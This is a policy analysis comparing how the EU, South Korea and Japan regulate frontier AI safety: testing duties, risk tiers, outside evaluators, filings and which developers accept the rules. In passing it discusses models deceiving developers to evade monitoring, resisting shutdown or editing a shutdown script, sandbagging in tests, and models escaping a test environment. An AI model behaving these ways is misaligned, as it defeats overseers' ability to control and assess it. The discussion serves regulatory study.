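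BSA wants to tie the Korean definitions of "risk" and "safety incident" to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, which would make MSIT's argument harder to defend. It cites California's SB 53 as a law that focuses on severe harm. However, by BSA's summary, one kind of critical incident under SB 53 requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

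No Japanese text requires the developer to do anything about the behaviour. The principle of controllability and the guideline's reference to unintended behaviour give the developer good reason to investigate, but it can lawfully ignore both.

### Listing risks or relying on general duties

The main argument for a general duty is that nobody can list every danger in advance. The Code's four risks reflect what experts feared in 2025. If a new kind of model threatened people's lives in an unforeseen way, Korea's wording would already cover it. A list may also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Companies that sign the Code must assess cyber offence for every model, but discrimination and privacy are only examples to consider, so safety teams will probably spend less time on them.

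The EU's list is open, so this argument, though good against a closed list, does not apply to it. Signatories assess the four specified risks and then look for others. Both the process for finding others and a general duty leave a lot to the company's judgement.

Listing a risk matters much more for loss of control than for weapons and cyberattacks, which any sensible reading of "life" and "safety" includes. A company assessing risks under a general duty will naturally look at past accidents, and loss of control has not caused a catastrophe. Some developers also consider the risk speculative. A list prevents them from leaving it out for that reason and makes omissions easy for a regulator to spot. It also gives governments the same risk to prepare for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose ways for policymakers to prepare for loss of control, and cite the EU Code and SB 53 among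 the frameworks that already address it.

BSA warns in its comments on the Korean notice that if companies must report every risk that materialises, however minor, they may assess fewer risks to avoid having to report them. BSA proposes narrowing the definitions, but its warning is also another argument for listing risks. The same incentive exists wherever companies choose which risks to assess, and a list of compulsory risks limits it without excusing them from reporting.

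## What developers must do

In the EU, the developer of an upper-tier model must test it, assess its systemic risks and reduce them. The voluntary Code of Practice turns those duties into a series of steps with deadlines. Korea's Article 32 imposes many of the same duties in a few lines and requires developers to send the results to MSIT. Japan recommends similar work but doesn't require it. Only the Code sets out a procedure for withholding a model, and it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

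### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55, on top of the documentation and copyright duties of every GPAI provider. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

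The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, how much risk may remain afterwards or when the provider must finish the work. A company that stays outside the Code still has to answer these questions. Under the last part of *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither a recognised code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

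CSET calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A company that signs the chapter agrees to the steps below.

### The safety framework

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risk across its models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the framework to set out the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards it would need at each level, and when it will run extra tests during training and use. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company goes ahead with a model, the framework must explain how.

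Management must approve the framework within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about an upper-tier model, and at least two weeks before the model's release. The developer must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The approval deadline can fall during training. For example, a developer that trained a 400-billion-parameter model over 104 days, and knew from the start that it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, would need an approved framework about two months before training ended.

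The company reviews the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if an incident or a change in its methods casts doubt on it. Each review must record any times the company broke its own framework, and why.

The framework also says who is responsible for what. The Code divides the work into four roles and describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
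- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run research or products.
- An internal audit function checks that the system works and reports to the board.

The third role matters most when a release is close, because without it the people whose work depends on shipping the model would also judge whether it is too dangerous. It is less clear how far a company may depart from this arrangement. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on the division of roles as the area most in need of clarification, and offers companies a checklist.

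### Testing the model

Once the company has identified the systemic risks, it writes scenarios for each. A scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The scenarios help the company decide what to test.

During development, the company can use quick automated tests at the points named in its framework. It must carry out the full assessment at least before release, and again whenever something seriously undermines the earlier conclusions.

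The full assessment has to measure what the model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, a practice called elicitation. Testers might give the model more time to reason, connect it to tools or fine-tune it. Under the Code, their efforts must at least match those of the attackers in the company's own scenarios. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing period for most risks and test methods.

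Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If a model never resists shutdown in 100 test runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without resistance. Both figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Under the Code, companies should minimise the risk of a model deliberately doing badly in tests, but researchers have no reliable method for doing so.

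Finally, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may express the result as a probability or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical". This flexibility is sensible where evidence is limited, but it makes different companies' estimates hard to compare.

### Outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, the company must normally have qualified outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without their express permission.

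The Code allows two exceptions. The first applies if the company looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The company may then go ahead without them, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the company knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no new way to cause the harm in question. A reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify if there is no good reason to think it unsafe.

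This second exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A company's new flagship should not qualify, because it will almost certainly score higher than the old one. However, the wording leaves unclear whether a model that skipped outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no outsider has tested.

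Outside testing continues after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. It also agrees not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

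None of these evaluators can veto a release, but the company has to report whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each systemic risk, the Code requires the company to define measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, and to explain which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

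Suppose a company worries that its model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. It asks volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty with the model's help, and scores their plans out of 100. Its framework might contain tiers like these, with invented figures:

| Average score | Tier | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 1 | Releases the model with ordinary safeguards |
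| 30 to 59 | 2 | Releases it with filters and monitoring for biology questions |
| 60 or more | 3 | Holds it back until stronger safeguards are ready |

The volunteers score 52 on average, which is in the second tier. But the company must add a safety margin because its test may understate what the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may get around the safeguards. If the company sets the margin at 10 points, it treats the result as 62 and does not release the model. If it had set the boundary at 75, it could have released the model.

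The Code lets the company set both the boundary and the margin. The company must give reasons for its choices, but the Code sets no figure for any of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

This method is harder to apply to loss of control, because the danger depends on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. The tiers may reflect tendencies but can't be based on them alone. A model that edits its shutdown script in three runs out of a hundred could remain in a low tier if it is too limited to do much harm afterwards. That may well be the right result, but it allows a company to find clear signs that a model resists shutdown and still judge the risk acceptable.

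If the company judges the risk unacceptable, or expects that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. It keeps the model off the market, restricts access, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary. The company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the beginning. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company whose half-trained model reached an unacceptable risk tier could not finish training before reducing the risk.

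### Safeguards and security

The Code lets the company choose its safeguards. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model.

This last condition is hard to meet for developers that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. One of the Code's examples is withholding the weights at first, as Mistral did with Large 4. A delay gives the developer time to find problems, but doesn't help with problems found after the weights are published.

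The security measures mainly protect the weights from theft. The company must at least plan for disloyal insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code doesn't name hostile states, which could spend far more, but a company that expects them to attack must plan for them too. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

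The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, so companies must also run them in isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. OpenAI tested its models in this general kind of environment before the Hugging Face breach, and the models escaped. But a model can break into another company's systems without moving its weights. The Code covers that risk through its assessments of cyber offence and loss of control, which depend more on the company's judgement than a list of security measures does.

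### The model report

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The central part explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. The company must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

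The report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI. Both requirements bear on models that a company uses internally. A regulator that reads these parts carefully could learn a good deal about automated AI research before its results reach the public.

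The report is due by the day the company places the model on the market. This deadline can be extended by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks.

The company has to update the report when something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as a near miss involving a similar model. It normally sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a released model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

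The Code does not require the company to wait for a response from the AI Office after submitting a report, so the company could start selling the model the same day.

### Korea's Article 32 and the safety notice

Developers of high-performance AI in Korea must identify, assess and mitigate risks, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. 김 (2026) still described the duties this way in November 2026 in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*.

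MSIT's guidelines are not binding, but they are much more detailed. Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that they place the safety duties on the developer that trained the AI, unless another company substantially modifies it. This settles a question that Article 32 leaves open. A tutoring company that builds an app on another company's frontier model would normally have none of these duties.

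According to Eichen, the guidelines expect the developer to look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and red-team tests. The developer then weighs each risk by factors such as how severe, likely and manageable it is. People from several disciplines who are independent of the development, business and marketing teams must do this work. The developer ranks the risks, plans safeguards and sends the plans for approval, with stricter requirements for greater risks. Afterwards it repeats the assessment to check whether the safeguards worked.

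The guidelines go further than the EU's Code in two respects. They call for updated assessments every quarter, while the Code normally requires a new model report every six months. They also require everyone who assesses the risks to be independent of other departments, whereas the Code's example arrangement separates only a senior executive from research and products. The assessors can still work for the company, however, and Eichen does not list outside testers among the requirements.

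The developer must submit its results within three months of determining that its AI meets the criteria. It must file again within one month if it discovers new risks or if a modification increases the risk. Baker Botts reported that the draft safety notice of September 2025 added a yearly submission.

Korea's deadlines are much looser than the EU's because they don't depend on the release date. If a company released a model on 1 March 2027 and determined that day that it met Korea's criteria, its Korean filing would be due on 1 June. Its EU report would be due on 1 March, or by 22 March if the AI Office allowed the full delay. A company that determined earlier that its model met the criteria would also have to file earlier in Korea, perhaps before release, so it has little reason to hurry.

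The notice could tighten the guidelines or make parts of them binding. In August 2026, BSA complained that the new draft did not seem to explain how it would relate to the existing guidelines. BSA also feared that companies would build documents and procedures around requirements that MSIT's working group might soon replace. The second complaint is less persuasive because Article 32 was already in force without a final text explaining how to comply with it.

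### Japan's guidance

Under the guideline of December 2025, companies should manage risk from research to practical use and keep revising their approach as the technology changes. Besides the steps on misuse and unintended behaviour, Clifford Chance lists several organisational measures: running an AI management system in line with international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, giving users the information they need to use AI properly, and considering plans for keeping the business running if an AI system fails. The guideline doesn't define "appropriate" development or set a minimum, so each company decides which measures suit it.

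Developers of the most advanced systems receive more specific advice. Japan's draft AI Guidelines for Business (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン案*) already had a separate section for companies involved with advanced AI. That section follows the Hiroshima code of conduct, under which developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing, look for vulnerabilities after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, and protect model weights against attackers and insiders. These measures broadly resemble those in the EU Code, but they don't include tiers, deadlines or reporting to a regulator.

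Japan's AI Promotion Act requires developers to cooperate with government measures, but this duty doesn't oblige them to test a model or write anything down. The same article also expects businesses to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, which suggests that promoting AI use was a priority for the legislature.

A Japanese company may still have practical reasons to follow the guidance. Clifford Chance notes that after an AI accident, a court considering whether the directors met their duties to the company would count having followed the guidance in their favour.

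### The three regimes side by side

| Step | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | Korea (Article 32, guidelines and draft notices) | Japan (guidance and the Hiroshima code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Framework approved at least two weeks before release | Risk management programme for the whole lifecycle | Management system recommended |
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation with full elicitation | Risk assessment drawing on red-team tests | Internal and outside testing recommended |
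| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | No general requirement | Recommended |
| Acceptable risk | Company sets measurable tiers and a safety margin | No stated test | No stated test |
| If the risk is too high | Company must not proceed until it is acceptable | Company mitigates and reassesses | Company should mitigate |
| Responsibility | Four roles, from the board to internal audit | Assessors independent of development and business teams | Left to the company |
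| Security | Protection against named kinds of attacker | Security weaknesses among the risks to assess | Security controls recommended |
| Filing | Model report by the day of release | Results within three months of the determination | None required |
| Updates | Normally every six months for the most capable models | Quarterly assessments; filing within a month of new or greater risks | Continuous improvement recommended |

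### Whether a developer must ever withhold a model

No binding text in the EU, South Korea or Japan sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep a model off the market. Each jurisdiction has wording that could lead to that result, but in quite different ways.

In the EU, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. If no safeguard sufficiently reduces a serious risk, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, the only mitigation left is not to release the model, and the Commission could reasonably argue that the article then requires this. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, expressly requires the remaining risk to be one that the provider judges acceptable.

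The Code fills this gap for companies that sign it, because they agree to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This requires more than documenting a process. For example, if a company's framework sets the limit at 60 and its model scores 62 with the safety margin included, the company must hold the model back or make it safer, even if a competitor is about to release something similar.

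The company could, however, change its framework, since nothing in the Code expressly prevents it from raising the limit from 60 to 75 after seeing the result. It would have to justify the new limit, record how and why the framework changed, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art", so the Office could object that no serious developer would accept the new limit. These rules don't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, but having to leave written evidence of how it reached that decision may deter it.

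Korea's duty to mitigate supports the same argument as the EU's, but less strongly. The guidelines require stricter approval for greater risks, but as Eichen describes them, they set no level of risk above which a model cannot be approved. A developer could find a serious risk when assessing a model, reduce it as far as it can, get approval from its most senior managers, release the model, and then report all of this accurately to MSIT.

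The Hiroshima code, which Japan relies on, contains the plainest statement against releasing a dangerous model. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. This provision has no exception for companies that followed a good process, but it includes no test for what counts as substantial, and the code is voluntary.

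### Developers marking their own work

Under the EU's Code, the same company chooses the limit, designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. Critics of self-assessment object that it does all this after spending heavily on the model and while competitors are preparing theirs. Without falsifying anything, it can set the limit a little above the score it expects, choose a test in which the model looks weak, or stop looking for better ways to elicit dangerous abilities. Two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

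Defenders of the Code reply that a regulator can test the reasoning behind a limit it didn't choose. A company that accepts scores of up to 75 has to explain why a model that raises untrained people's scores to 74 is not dangerous. The AI Office can check that explanation against the test samples, the outside evaluators' reports and other companies' frameworks. If most developers hold a model back at 60, a company that chose 75 will find its limit harder to justify.

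Governments also have good reasons not to choose the threshold score themselves. Nobody yet knows which scores on which tests indicate real danger. A figure written into law would soon be out of date, and it would encourage developers to train their models for that test. Companies know their own models best, and trying several methods is useful while the science is immature.

Britain regulates offshore oil platforms in a similar way. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain made offshore operators write their own "safety case", an argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough. As under the Code, the operator does most of the analysis, but the regulator has to accept the safety case before the platform can operate. The Code has no equivalent step.

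The missing step weakens the defenders' reply considerably. A regulator that finds a mistake in the reasoning three weeks after release can still demand changes to a model offered through an API, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reply also depends on the AI Office having people who can find the mistake, which Benifei doubts.

In Korea, MSIT has even less to examine. It receives the developer's results, perhaps three months after release, but the developer doesn't have to state in advance what result would lead it to hold the model back. So MSIT can check whether the assessment was thorough, but it can't judge the decision against a standard the company set for itself. Japanese developers don't have to send their reasoning to anyone.

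## Legal force, and which developers have accepted the rules

The EU and South Korea both legally require frontier developers to manage risk, but most of the detail on how to do it is in texts with less legal force. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, Korea's safety notice was still a draft in late August 2026, and Japan's guidelines are not backed by an enforceable duty. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code in full. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

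### Four degrees of legal force

| Degree of force | Example | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Article 55 of the EU AI Act; Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act | It breaks the law |
| Voluntary code that shows compliance with a binding duty | EU Code of Practice | It must prove in another way that it meets the duty |
| Administrative notice | MSIT's safety notice, if adopted | It breaks the Article 32 duty as the notice specifies it |
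| Guidance with no enforceable duty behind it | Japan's guideline of December 2025 | It breaks no law |

MSIT's existing guidelines are harder to place, because they aren't binding themselves but explain a duty that is.

### What a company gains by signing the EU Code

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice, and Article 55 lets a provider rely on one to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, must first judge the code adequate. The Commission confirmed the present Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

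Signing the Code mainly gives a company a more predictable relationship with the regulator. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A signatory can point to its framework, tests and model report, while a company that relies on Article 55 alone has to persuade officials that its own approach to mitigation is adequate. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

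Signing the Code does not create a contract, however, and the Act sets no fine for breaking the Code itself. Suppose a signatory releases a new flagship model without the outside testing that the Code normally requires. To punish the company, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, for example that the evaluation was not state of the art. The missing test would be good evidence of a breach, because the company had agreed to it. But the company could reply that its internal tests were just as demanding, and Recital 114 of the Act would help its case, since it refers to "internal or independent external testing".

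Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to sign an updated version. If the Office tightened the rules on outside testing, for example, a company could decline to sign. The company would still have to meet its duties under Article 55, and leaving would attract attention, but if the Office made the Code much stricter, some signatories might leave.

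The Office also promised that, at first, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they couldn't implement everything immediately, for example the cybersecurity measures. This leniency was reasonable in the summer of 2025, when the Code was a few weeks old, but the case for it is much weaker now that companies have had more than a year.

### What a company outside the Code must prove

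A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. It must tell the AI Office which measures it has taken and explain how they meet those duties. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how these companies work.

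The Code therefore influences even the companies that rejected it. For example, a developer that uses no outside evaluators would have to list this as a gap and explain what it does instead. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

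That wording matters if it reflects how officials think. A non-signatory must comply with the Act but not with the Code, which is more demanding in places. Since the Commission can no longer give a code general validity, it would have to defend a decision against a non-signatory under Article 55. It could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but not as a rule that the company had broken.

A company can also sign only some chapters of the Code, and it loses the benefits only for the chapters it left out. Providers with no systemic-risk model may also sign the Safety and Security chapter if they specify which of their models they will apply it to, so a signature on that chapter doesn't show that a company has a frontier model.

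### Korea's safety notice and guidelines

Korean ministries often put technical detail in a notice (*gosi*). Some notices only instruct officials, but Korean courts generally treat a notice as binding on companies when a statute delegates the matter to the ministry and the notice stays within that delegation. MSIT's safety notice appears to meet this test, since Article 32(3) of the AI Basic Act leaves the specific methods of carrying out the safety duty to a notice. BSA also describes the draft notice as binding regulation and has asked for it to be postponed, which would make less sense if it were only advice.

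MSIT's guidelines set a three-month deadline for developers to submit their safety results. A developer that took five months would depart from the ministry's advice, but it could argue that it had still complied with Article 32. If an adopted notice contained the same deadline, as the September 2025 draft did, filing late would breach the developer's duty under that article.

A notice can fill in the Act's details but can't extend the Act. MSIT could not use one to lower the compute threshold, for example, because the presidential decree sets it. A developer could also challenge any requirement that went beyond "methods" of carrying out the duty.

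The guidelines have some practical weight because MSIT, which wrote them, also decides whom to investigate. Cooley calls them interpretive and likely to evolve, but also the best current guide to how the law will apply. A developer that follows them has a good answer if MSIT later criticises its work. But Korea has no formal finding, like the one for the EU Code, that following a particular text is an adequate way to comply. Companies also don't sign the guidelines, so outsiders can't look up which developers accept them.

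### How Japan's guidance gains practical weight

Japan's December 2025 guideline has a statutory basis in Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act and the duty to cooperate with government measures, but neither makes it enforceable. According to Clifford Chance, the guideline also covers overseas companies that provide AI services in Japan, so it is addressed to both OpenAI and NTT.

The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. It can also take "other necessary measures", a phrase whose scope the Act leaves unclear. Clifford Chance suggests companies may want to follow the guideline so that the government doesn't use this power against them. The power is probably limited, because the phrase comes at the end of a list of mild measures. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials from treating a company unfavourably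 for declining to follow administrative guidance.

Reputation may matter more. Japanese news outlets reported that the government would probably be able to name companies in serious cases, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could be a powerful deterrent in a business culture that values reputation highly. However, the guideline the government eventually issued doesn't mention naming companies. A company also has less to fear from publicity if the public can't tell whether its safety testing was adequate.

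Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, expect the AI Guidelines for Business to influence courts, government purchasing, investors' assessments and the informal guidance that ministries give companies.

Government purchasing gives guidance the most direct legal effect. If a ministry writes the guidelines into a contract for an AI service, the developer has to follow them. But the developer owes that duty only to the ministry, and it can sell to other customers instead if it finds the terms too strict.

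Courts can use guidelines to decide what a careful company would have done. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's network and the hospital sued the developer, a judge might ask whether the developer had done the red teaming that the guidelines recommend. The risk of such a lawsuit gives companies a reason to follow the guidelines and keep records. But courts act only after the damage is done, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

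Sector regulators can also act. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator formally warned OpenAI about transparency and safeguards for personal data. Inoue and Kamata write that such warnings are not legally binding but set a baseline for compliance. By July 2025 the regulator had issued no further public warnings to AI companies.

This example is only limited evidence for soft guidance, because the privacy regulator enforces a binding statute and OpenAI knew that stronger measures could follow if it ignored the warning. No Japanese regulator enforces a statute on the dangerous capabilities of AI models. Inoue and Kamata think ministries may eventually issue binding rules for sectors such as health care and critical infrastructure. Those rules might govern a hospital's use of a frontier model, but they wouldn't necessarily govern how the developer tests whether the model could help someone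 make weapons.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Japan's other main instrument is a questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched it in February 2025 at the G7's request. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the 11 actions in the G7 code of conduct and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full and names the organisation.

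The first version produced 25 reports in 2025. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and new material on AI agents. It also simplified the form so that smaller organisations could take part.

More than 50 organisations pledged to complete a report using the new version, and the OECD asked those that wanted to appear in its next review to submit theirs by 1 September. By 19 November, fewer than half of the organisations that pledged had a new report on the OECD's website. Mistral pledged one but has never filed any report. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks also pledged new reports but had only their 2025 ones on the site.

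The OECD does not review or verify the answers before it publishes them, and says that taking part does not certify compliance with the code of conduct. Almost anyone can take part. The only two Korean organisations that have filed are Fayston Preparatory School and a firm called By My Side Labs.

### Foreign developers' representatives in Korea

Article 36 of Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies with no Korean address or place of business to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to MSIT. A company has to do this if it meets any one of four conditions, as the lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains:

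- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, which the International Trade Administration converts to $662 million.
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million).
- It had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.
- MSIT has fined it for disobeying an order under the Act.

These conditions don't depend on training compute, so a company may need a representative even if none of its systems is high-performance AI. If it has such a system, the representative submits the results of the company's safety work under Article 32. The representative also asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI and helps check the safety documents for high-impact systems. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the company as having broken it. The EU has a similar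 requirement for GPAI providers based outside the Union.

ZDNet Korea reported on 7 August 2026 that only Anthropic had completed the process. MSIT had asked Google to correct its filing, and OpenAI had not finished its own. According to DigitalToday reporter Seulgi Son, Anthropic's representative is its Korean subsidiary, and the named person is a legal executive at Anthropic's headquarters.

OpenAI has a Korean representative under the country's privacy law, but that is a separate requirement. MSIT says the duty to appoint a representative under the AI Basic Act already applies, and that the grace period defers only the punishment for not doing so. Even after the grace period, the fine is a flat 20 million won (about $13,000), which is negligible for any of these companies.

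An official told Son that companies worry less about the penalty than about how much authority a representative would have and how complying in Korea might affect their contracts. Industry sources told ZDNet Korea that companies already in regular contact with MSIT saw no urgency, and that some were waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules. A bill from May 2026 would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to choose it first as their representative.

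MSIT says a company with a Korean subsidiary still needs a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. Such companies might also argue that the subsidiary already gives them an address in the country, so they don't need one. MSIT's reading suits the purpose of the rule, since staff at a local sales office may know nothing about how the model was trained, but the wording of Article 36 is less clear.

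No developer is publicly known to have submitted results under Article 32. A company may have filed privately or concluded that none of its systems meets all three criteria, so the lack of public filings doesn't prove that anyone has broken the law.

### Which developers have accepted the rules

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which has signed one chapter. The list is slightly shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, but it still includes the large developers Kroet named, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

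The Hiroshima column gives the publication dates of reports up to 19 November 2026, and the Korean column shows the position on 7 August. Some developers marked "None completed" may not meet any of the conditions for needing a representative, so the entry does not necessarily mean that a company has broken Korean law.

| Developer | EU Code | Hiroshima reports | Korean representative |
|---|---|---|---|
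| OpenAI | Signed in full | 15 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | Not completed |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 15 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | Named and reported |
| Google | Signed in full | 18 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | Filing under correction |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | 15 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | None completed |
| Amazon | Signed in full | 31 October 2025 | None completed |
| Meta | Refused | None | None completed |
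| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | None | None completed |
| Mistral (France) | Signed in full | None, despite a pledge | None completed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (China) | Not signed | None | None completed |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage (Korea) | Not signed | None | Not needed |
| NTT (Japan) | Not signed | 11 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | None completed |
| Rakuten (Japan) | Not signed | 23 April 2025; 2 October 2026 | None completed |
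| SoftBank (Japan) | Not signed | 16 April 2025 | None completed |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | Not signed | 11 April 2025 | None completed |

The Korean and Japanese developers have little reason to sign the EU Code unless they offer a general-purpose model in Europe. Even then, most of their models would probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so only the transparency and copyright chapters would matter to them.

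The absence of Chinese signatories matters more. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights in the EU, and if any of those models exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has the same duties as OpenAI, whether or not it has signed.

### Why Meta and xAI held back

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI supported the safety provisions but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences but signed the whole Code.

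The US government sided with the companies and accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. The Commission replies that companies can decline to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. Meta may choose its own methods but has to show that they work, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission adds in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

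This answers the complaint about compulsion fairly well, but only partly answers Meta's complaint about scope. When the Commission found the Code adequate, it decided that following the Code was enough to comply with the Act, but some of the Code could still be unnecessary, as Meta argues. Meta has a reasonable case on some details, such as the 20 business days for outside testing or the four roles in risk management, neither of which appears in Article 55. Its case is weaker on the main steps, because a company can hardly assess and mitigate a risk without testing the model and deciding what level of risk it will accept.

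Meta does accept some safety commitments. In September 2026 it joined xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia in signing a White House pledge that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. One explanation is that Meta dislikes commitments that a regulator can use to judge compliance with legal duties. Another is that refusing the President of the United States would have had worse consequences for Meta than refusing the Commission.

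Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Meta's position will become less comfortable if the AI Office visibly gives non-signatories more scrutiny. If the Office treats everyone alike, companies may come to see the Code as a "voluntary gesture". Giving non-signatories more scrutiny could, however, lead an Office with few staff to spend its time on Meta because Meta didn't sign, even if a signatory had the more dangerous model.

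### Whether acceptance is informative

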